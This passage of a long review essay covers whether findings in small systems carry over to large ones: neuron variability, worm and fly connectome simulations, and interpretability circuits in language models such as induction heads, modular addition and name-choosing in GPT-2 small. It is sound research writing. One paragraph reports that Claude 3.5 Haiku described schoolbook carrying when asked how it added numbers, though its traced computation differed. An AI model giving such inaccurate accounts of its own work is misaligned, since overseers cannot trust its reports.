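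Two of the conductances explain most of this. Sodium flowing in starts a spike, and potassium flowing out ends it and gets the cell ready for another. A neuron needs plenty of both to fire a second spike in the same burst, so it fires only one if either is low. The first two rows below are neurons from the study:

| | Sodium conductance | Potassium conductance | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
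| Neuron A | 400 | 20 (low) | 1 |
| Neuron B | 50 (low) | 100 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 225 | 60 | Probably more than 1, since neither is low |

One neuron in the study had almost exactly these average values, 229 and 60. It fired more than one spike per burst, but its other conductances also differed from those of A and B.

On a graph of sodium against potassium, the one-spike neurons form an L, with one arm where sodium is low and the other where potassium is low. Their average falls between the arms, where there are no one-spike neurons. Golowasch and colleagues made 500 more neurons with values within one standard deviation of that average, and only 28% fired one spike.

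Averaging worked for the neurons that fired several spikes per burst, so it is not always a mistake. But a researcher who measured sodium in one group of cells and potassium in another would find only that both tend to be low. Seeing the L requires measuring both in the same cell.

So the "typical" neuron that researchers assemble from careful measurements may not exist in any animal. Generalizing from a single good example is no safer. According to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, early researchers assumed that one clear example of a connection between two neurons held in general.

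### The worm's wiring and its signals

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, long before any other animal's. Even that map involved some extrapolation. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a composite of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* says that earlier attempts at a whole diagram assumed, without justification, that some neurons were representative of others. Researchers have since filled the gaps and mapped about ten more worms.

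A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It often does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is or how quickly it acts. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but excites it by releasing another. Partly because such information is missing, the OpenWorm project, which set out in 2011 to simulate the whole worm, has demonstrated basic crawling but not the animal's full range of behaviour. The project had to borrow data on many ion channels from other species.

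Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured what the wiring transmits. They engineered worms so that light could activate any chosen neuron while a microscope recorded the activity of the others. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons this way, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs (6%), the neuron that wasn't activated by light responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

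They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, estimating the sign of each connection from the genes the cells express. Measured responses tended to be larger where the simulation predicted large ones, but the predicted and measured strengths matched badly. The simulation scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

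The simulation might have had the wrong strengths and signs for its connections. To check, the team adjusted them to fit the measurements as closely as possible, without adding any connections. The match improved but was still poor, so either the simulation was too simple or signals were travelling by routes that weren't on the map.

Neurons can also signal outside the wiring, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this signalling, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better than those of normal worms. For example, a neuron called RID has few, weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three particular types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the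 mutants. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through these chemicals, and they do so about as fast as other pairs.

The experiment has weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and their added genes had left them much less active than normal. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that could account for some of the mismatch. But part of the mismatch doesn't depend on the simulation, because many pairs of directly connected neurons showed no response.

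Randi and colleagues also used the measured responses to predict how the neurons' activity rises and falls together without stimulation. These predictions were better than any they could make from the wiring. More recently, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulated a small core of neurons that control crawling, which is an easier target than the whole head, and compared the simulated responses with Randi's map.

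Randi and colleagues suggest that signalling through fluid may matter less in bigger animals, since drifting chemicals take longer to cross a larger brain. If they are right, the worm is an unusually hard case for wiring diagrams, and we shouldn't assume that a mammal's wiring diagram would predict as poorly.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The central brain of an adult fruit fly has more than 125,000 neurons. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated all of them using a very simple model of a neuron. Each model neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level. When a neuron that connects to it fires, the voltage rises or falls in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.

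The model makes drastic assumptions. All neurons are identical except for their connections and the chemical each is thought to release, which determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The model leaves out drifting chemicals, and no neuron fires until something stimulates it. Almost all the parameters come from earlier work on flies, and the only adjustable one is how much one synapse changes the voltage of the next cell.

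The team first stimulated the neurons that taste sugar. In a living fly, this extends the proboscis, the feeding tube. In the simulation, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired every time. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model's success therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring.

A harder test involved 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The team predicted which types would move the proboscis when activated, then activated each type with light in living flies:

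| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model predicted 95% of the types correctly, but predicting no movement every time would have scored 87%. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, because ten of the 11 were correct. Only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, so 11 random picks would have included one or two of them.

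Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions across all their experiments, and 91% held. Without the 106 types in the table, the figure is 84%.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. One group of taste neurons responds to low levels of salt, and researchers had thought it attracted flies. The model predicted that it would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food, and experiments confirmed both points. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming of the antennae, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell, although the direct connections alone suggest that both would. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons block the second group, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

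Most of the errors have known causes. The model wrongly predicted that a neuron named Phantom would not move the proboscis. Phantom is thought to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to release the kind of drifting chemical that caused problems in the worm.

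### Wiring plus a job to do

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added another kind of information, the task the circuit performs. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the wiring from local reconstructions and repeated it across 721 columns of the eye's grid. This is also extrapolation, but the fly's eye is almost perfectly regular, so the typicality assumption is safe here.

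The connectome supplied the number of synapses, and other data supplied their signs. This left 734 unknown numbers, including how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong one synapse is for each pair of types. To find them, the team trained the network to estimate motion in film clips, the way engineers train artificial networks. The training used no recordings of neurons. The team trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies.

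Many neurons in the visual system respond mainly to light getting brighter or mainly to light getting dimmer. Experiments had established this preference for 32 types of neuron, and the ten models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect moving edges.

Versions of the model with random values for the 734 numbers also predicted the brightness preferences well, so the perfect score there is due to the wiring and its signs. The random versions predicted the direction of motion badly, so training was essential for that.

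Even together, the wiring and the task did not determine a unique answer. In living flies, T4c neurons prefer upward motion. Some of the 50 networks got this right, but in others T4c preferred downward motion or had no preference. The upward group had the lowest average error on the task, but the downward group's error was less than half a percent higher. The lobster circuits had the same problem, with different mechanisms producing nearly the same performance. Here, though, a single measurement of T4c's true preference is enough to rule out the wrong networks, and the ones that remain also make the right predictions for two of the neurons that supply T4c.

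### Why the fly models did better

The contrast with the worm comes partly from the questions each team asked. Shiu's team mostly asked which neurons matter to a particular movement, and said that the model's exact firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. Randi's team compared response strengths in thousands of pairs of neurons. The worm's wiring also did reasonably well on a coarser test of whether large predicted responses went with larger measured ones.

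Both fly teams also chose well-studied systems and used information about the whole. Shiu and colleagues knew which neurons carry taste signals into the feeding circuit and which motor neurons carry commands out of it. Lappalainen and colleagues knew that the visual circuit has to detect motion. Researchers with a map of a little-studied region whose function is unknown would have neither advantage.

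The signs of the connections were essential too. When Lappalainen's team inferred them through training, the predictions of brightness preference got worse. Results were also poor when the team used only which types of neuron connect to each other, without the detailed wiring of individual cells.

A further reason is that each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested the effect of this sparseness in artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its wiring and its task, without the connection strengths. The typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. A network with fewer connections has fewer ways to do the task. When the team also had rough measurements of the strengths, the correlation was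 above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

The simulated fly brain must also be wrong in many places, yet these errors did not ruin its predictions about feeding. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests why. It uses calculations from the connectome to identify small groups of neurons that hardly affect the rest when stimulated, which would make the fly's brain nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. Experiments still have to confirm this.

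Predictions about poorly understood circuits would be a better test. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used wiring alone to predict that six types of neuron help the fly to see shapes, leaving others to test this. Newer maps will also allow tests on other behaviours. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because the neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, were incomplete in their map. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had mapped the entire brain and nerve cord of a male fly, so a model could follow a signal much closer to the legs and wings.

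### Pieces of the mammalian brain

Nobody has a connectome of a mammal's brain. The Blue Brain Project tried to simulate brain tissue without one. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), by Henry Markram and colleagues, describes a digital version of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

They had shapes and electrical recordings for only a sample of cells, so they sorted these into types and filled the volume with copies and variations of them. Then they worked out where the branches of different cells would touch, and removed contacts until the numbers matched the available measurements. Nobody had measured the connections between most pairs of types, so they used the same procedure to predict them.

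The simulated tissue reproduced several experimental results that the team hadn't used to build it, which is evidence that the method captures something about cortical activity. But an isolated piece of cortex has no senses or muscles, so these results aren't evidence about behaviour. Generalising from this piece to the rest of the cortex would also require the cortex to be much the same everywhere.

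Researchers can now check the wiring directly. In the MICrONS project, whose main results appeared in 2025, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse while it watched films, then sliced up the same tissue and traced its wiring. This cubic millimetre of brain contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people have corrected the computer's tracing for only a small fraction of the cells. Researchers could take a sparse sample of these neurons, fill in the rest by the Blue Brain method, and compare the predicted connections with the real ones.

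In the MICrONS data, neurons that respond to similar things in the films connect more often than expected from the positions of their branches. A method that places synapses wherever suitable cells touch would miss this pattern.

A cubic millimetre is only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and much of the input to that piece comes from outside it. To see how widely activity spreads through the brain during a simple behaviour, the International Brain Laboratory recorded 139 mice making decisions in 12 laboratories. Each mouse saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) reports the recordings, which covered 621,733 neurons in 279 areas of the brain.

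Signals related to what the mouse saw were fairly restricted at first, while signals related to its coming movement turned up almost everywhere. A researcher who had studied only one of those areas would have found activity that predicted the choice, and could easily have concluded that the area made the decision. But activity can predict a choice without causing it, and recordings alone can't show whether it does. Randi's team avoided this problem by activating neurons directly.

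The map also combines data from many animals. Each probe recorded about 900 neurons on average, from a brain with about 70 million, so no single mouse's recordings come close to covering the whole brain. The pooled recordings show where signals usually appear. If mice differ as much as crabs do, a model built from the pooled data could fail in the same way that averaging failed for the one-spike neurons.

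### A hundred trillion random synapses

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Those are roughly the numbers in a human brain, but matching them does not alone make the simulation a working copy of one.

The human wiring diagram that such a copy would need does not exist. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Feng's team instead used brain scans to divide the brain into about 20,000 blocks. They gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and used scans of the brain's fibres to set how likely the blocks were to connect. The program then chose the individual synapses at random. To save memory, it doesn't store most of them, but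 generates the same random synapses again whenever a neuron fires. The model doesn't learn, because its connections never change.

The results are mainly about computing. The program kept 91% of its efficiency as the team increased the model's size and the number of processors together, which is a considerable engineering achievement. The evidence about the brain consists of plots of spikes from 5,638 neurons under two sets of conditions, one meant to represent epilepsy and the other normal activity. The team describes the normal plot as steadier but does not compare either plot with recorded spikes. It also acknowledges an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals from brain scanners.

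Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes. Feng's team has not yet shown that its human-scale model does either. The shuffled fly brain had the right number of neurons and the right overall distribution of connection strengths, but it failed to move the proboscis in 99 of 100 attempts, which is a reason to expect little from Feng's model. The human-scale model has realistic connections between regions, which the shuffled fly brain lacked, but its wiring is otherwise random too.

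The program ran at 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, which is inside Carlsmith's range for the human brain. This doesn't support his range, because the computer would have to perform some task that a brain performs, and it was given no task.

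## Do circuits found in small networks recur in large ones?

Researchers can read the exact strength of every connection in an artificial neural network, switch off any component, and run the same input again. For a few very small networks, this has produced nearly complete explanations. Researchers have most thoroughly followed two circuits into large language models, one that copies and one that adds. Large models often contain a counterpart to a small network's circuit, but it doesn't always contribute as much to the output.

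### A circuit that copies

Suppose a text begins "Ada Lovelace wrote to Ada", and each word is one token. The copying circuit is the pair of attention heads that completes the second "Ada" with "Lovelace".

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next position. Position 2 now holds "Lovelace" and a record that "Ada" came before it.
2. A head in a later layer compares the current token, the "Ada" at position 5, with those records. It finds a match at position 2.
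3. The later head copies the token at position 2, which makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word.

The later head is called an induction head. The circuit usually takes two layers because the induction head uses the earlier head's output. The circuit works for any tokens, including sequences that never appeared in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues therefore identified induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by showing models a sequence of random tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

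### From copying to learning from context

Language models predict the later words of a text better than the earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. In models with more than one layer, the loss was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Since the loss is a natural logarithm, the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of this "in-context learning" in transformers of any size.

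"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, most of the improvement in in-context learning came abruptly, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction heads. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, one-layer models improved too. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all the in-context learning.

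Most transformers also have MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process the information at each position separately. The team's ratings of its own evidence get weaker with MLP layers and with size:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
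| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The team had no ablations for its full-scale models and instead gave examples from one with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some heads that passed the random-token test also did more abstract matching. One attended to the corresponding words of a sentence in another language. Another was given a made-up list with each line labelled by category, such as a colour and an animal or a month and a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These examples show what a few heads can do, but not how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them.

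The final argument was an explicit extrapolation from small models to large ones. The two looked alike on all the team's measurements, so the mechanism was probably the same. But the team pointed out that larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which could form in the same window and account for much of the behavior. It rated the extrapolation as "analogy".

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran the missing ablations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They also changed the measure, giving each model ten examples of a task, such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", followed by a new word, and counting correct answers. Literal copying helps little with this task because the new word has not appeared before.

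Researchers have compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find function-vector heads, they scramble the answers in the examples, then replace one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

At first, removing induction heads seemed to hurt accuracy. But induction heads and function-vector heads resemble each other, and a typical function-vector head scores higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.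 In the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally, so extrapolating from that model alone would have given the wrong result for the larger ones.

This does not refute the 2022 hypothesis, which was about loss at later tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Induction heads may also matter during training. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed later, so a trained model might no longer need a mechanism that it needed earlier. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training.

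### Adding on a circle

The second circuit does modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but began to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

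The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. On an ordinary clock face, the method works like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. Combine the angles using two trigonometric identities:

   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

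   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. Every possible answer is then scored by the cosine of the angle between it and this point, and the answer with the highest score is chosen.

With one circle the margin is narrow. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours they would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes and adds up the scores. Here is the same sum with a second circle on which each hour is 150°:

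| Possible answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle with 30° steps | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Circle with 150° steps | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The lead over the runner-up grows from 0.13 to 1. (The answers not shown mirror these, so 1 scores the same as 3.)

The trained network used five circles, one for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues ablated those five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they ablated all the others, performance improved slightly. They also replaced the network's scores with the weighted sum of five cosines that the explanation predicts, and the loss on new pairs fell by about 80%. Few claims about a mechanism have better evidence, but all of this evidence comes from networks trained for this one task.

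### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two nearly identical one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other's attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both placed the numbers on circles and added correctly, but the team concluded that only the one with ordinary attention used the rotation method described above, which they called the clock.

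The second network's method is called the pizza because it uses the inside of the circle. The network averages the two points to find their midpoint. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 1, 12 and 2, 8 and 6, and 9 and 5 all add up to 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This avoids multiplying the two inputs, which is difficult with fixed attention.

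The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. Extra circles make up for this. The pizza network was right 33% of the time with one circle and 91% with three, while the clock network was right every time with three. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores on a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

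When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza method to the clock method, at a point that depended on the network's width. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. These results are discouraging for extrapolation, since changing one setting was enough to change how a tiny network solved a simple problem.

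In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the methods are really different. They argue that all these networks follow one general strategy, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. For example, a number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and of 4 when divided by 7, must be 18. This example is exact, while the networks narrow the candidates only approximately. The theory predicts that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in the networks they trained.

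In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then downloaded the original clock and pizza networks and compared the signals entering their MLP layers. In both networks, the signals formed a flat disc, which is the pizza's shape. The team concluded that the clock, as first described, does not occur naturally. One design without attention produced a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead, so the networks were not all alike even at this level.

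Whether two networks use the same method depends partly on how much detail the description includes. A less detailed description fits more networks but gives less information about each. Knowing the general strategy is enough to predict that a new network will probably use several circles, but not what will happen if someone changes a particular weight, which was the test of understanding that Olah and colleagues proposed.

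Researchers can also miss a circuit because they use the wrong tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks that multiply modulo a prime number. Their method had looked messier than the one used for addition because researchers had analyzed it with a tool suited to addition. The networks multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 4 is 3<sup>4</sup>, so their product is 3<sup>6</sup>, which is 1. An analysis suited to multiplication shows the same circles found in networks that add. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar method in a very different kind of network, one that generates images of the answers.

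The circle account has also been applied too broadly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended it to a broader class of operations, including reordering lists. McCracken and colleagues report that another team later examined networks trained on reordering under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

### Addition in language models

A language model learns ordinary addition, in which 9 plus 5 makes 14, from text that is mostly about other things. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the toy model's circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

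All three models represented numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of 2 shows whether a number is odd or even. The models also represented a number's size along a straight line, which combines with a circle to make a helix, the shape of a spring.

To check that the models used this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark altered it during a calculation. They might give a model 12 + 48, replace its representation of 12 with the helix point for 37, and measure how far its output shifted towards 85. In GPT-J, the helix point had 86% of the effect of inserting the model's own representation of 37. They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads carry both numbers to the final position, a few MLP layers in the middle build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

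The researchers could not find the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the toy network. The helix also did not fully describe how the models represent numbers. It did worse than a general-purpose statistical summary of the same data on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, reached a different conclusion about the same kind of model. It argues that a language model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method, with individual neurons each applying a simple rule. For 37 + 48, one neuron might favour answers in the 80s and another answers that end in 5, and enough such rules together pick out 85.

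The two accounts may be closer than they sound. A neuron that reads the circle of 10 would respond to every answer ending in 5, which would look like a simple rule to someone studying that neuron alone. The accounts differ on whether such rules belong to an organised procedure, and the evidence for a procedure should be in the step that is missing in GPT-J.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

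The toy network's predictions have had mixed success:

| Prediction from the toy network | Result in language models |
|---|---|
| Numbers lie on several circles | Held in all three open models, with a line added |
| The sum lies on circles too | Held in all three, less clearly in Llama3.1-8B |
| The network combines angles by trigonometric identities | Not shown |
| One method does the whole calculation | Doubtful, given the heuristics and the two paths in Claude |

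The toy network was most useful as a source of hypotheses. Kantamneni and Tegmark knew to test for rotation because researchers had already found it in a network small enough to take apart. But nothing in the toy network suggested that the circles would repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, or that a separate estimate of size would help.

### Size and design

Following one circuit into a few larger models does not settle what changes with size. The Pythia models are useful for studying this because their developers trained many sizes on the same data and published snapshots from throughout training. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked several circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. According to Trott, their main finding was that the circuits developed in fairly similar ways across sizes. The heads doing a job sometimes changed during training,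 but the overall method stayed the same.

Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied how a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The standard techniques still identified the heads responsible, but explaining what those heads did was harder. Some seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as second or third, but this explained only part of their behaviour when the team replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters.

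*Architecture, Not Scale* compares three sizes of Pythia with three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models. The study removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. One task was to complete sentences such as "After Priya and Tom sat down, Tom handed a cup to". The others were to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens and to recall facts. The table shows how many removals each took:

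| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The differences between families are much larger than those between sizes. The study attributes this to the design of the attention layers. Each head in Pythia has its own components for selecting and passing on information, whereas groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share some of these components, which saves memory. Many recent models have a similar design to Qwen2.5's.

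This result undermines the view that circuits always spread out as models grow. The conclusion about design is less secure because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and methods, a limitation acknowledged in the study, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention.

The counts may not be comparable either. Removing a shared component in Qwen2.5-7B can disable seven heads at once, so six removals could disable up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important component for both names and facts was in the first layer. Removing it might disrupt every later layer, so performance could drop even if the component isn't part of the mechanism that handles names or facts.

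### Five ways for circuits to be the same

Several of these disagreements arise because researchers mean different things when they say that two models have the same circuit. Trott separates five meanings, borrowing from neuroscientists, who have to match up cells in animals whose circuits vary as much as the lobsters' do:

| Kind of match | What the two circuits share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Heads in small and large models continue repeated sequences |
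| Positional | Their place in the network | Induction heads tend to be in the early or middle layers |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | Induction heads form after a few billion tokens |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | An induction head relies on a head that records the preceding token |
| Configurational | Their geometry | Numbers lie on circles |

Two circuits can do the same job through different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some induction heads in GPT-2, an older language model, do the same job as in the "Ada Lovelace" example but work differently. An earlier partner head finds where the current token appeared before and passes on that position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Someone who used the standard account to predict the effect of ablating the partner head could be wrong.

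A familiar attention pattern isn't enough to establish even that two circuits have the same function. In the smallest Pythia model in *Architecture, Not Scale*, one head put about two-thirds of its attention where an induction head should, yet the model did worse than chance at predicting the repeated token.

Trott tested previous-token heads, which work with later heads in the standard copying circuit, for two of the five kinds of match. The study used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each size with the same design but different random starting weights.

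These heads emerged at about the same time in nearly all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. That is slightly before the period when Olsson's team saw induction heads form, as expected if induction heads depend on them. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

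The position of the strongest head matched much less well, even among models of the same size. In the 14-million-parameter models, for instance, it tended to be in either the third or the fourth layer.

The timing matches partly because of how it was measured, since any two curves that start low, rise and level off will look similar. The study also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the model's predictions, and its largest model was less than a hundredth the size of Chinchilla. Within the range of sizes it covered, someone who finds such a head in one Pythia model can predict roughly when its counterpart will form in another, but still has to search the layers to find it.

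## How much of a model's behaviour a known circuit explains

A circuit can have counterparts in many models and still explain little of what any one of them does. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. One of its circuits has become a standard test case.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the choice to three main groups of attention heads:

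1. Duplicate-token heads register that the second "John" repeats an earlier name.
2. S-inhibition heads (S is for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they turn later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It includes induction heads and previous-token heads, which together can complete "Ada" with "Lovelace", but here they mark where "John" first appeared instead of predicting the word after it. Two "negative" name movers make the right name less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight backup name movers take over when the regular ones are missing.

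The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They wrote versions of each sentence with three unrelated names, so that no answer was right. Then they replaced the signal one head sent to one later component with the signal it sent when the model read the altered sentence. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, they counted that connection as part of the circuit.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

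They measured the preference by the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for "Mary" to its probability for "John". The average was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over the altered sentences.

A circuit is faithful if it does a task about as well alone as the whole model does. "Interpretability in the Wild" tested this on a circuit in GPT-2 small that predicts which of two names completes a sentence. The correct name's logit exceeded the other's by an average of 3.10 for the circuit alone and 3.56 for the whole model, so the circuit recovered 87% of the difference. A gap of 3.10 makes the correct name about 22 times as likely as the other, compared with 35 times for a gap of 3.56.

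Faithfulness can miss a lot. If a model has two parallel routes to the same answer, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. So Wang and colleagues also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model and checking that the two still matched. In symbols, if F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the model, then for every set K of heads in the circuit

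|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

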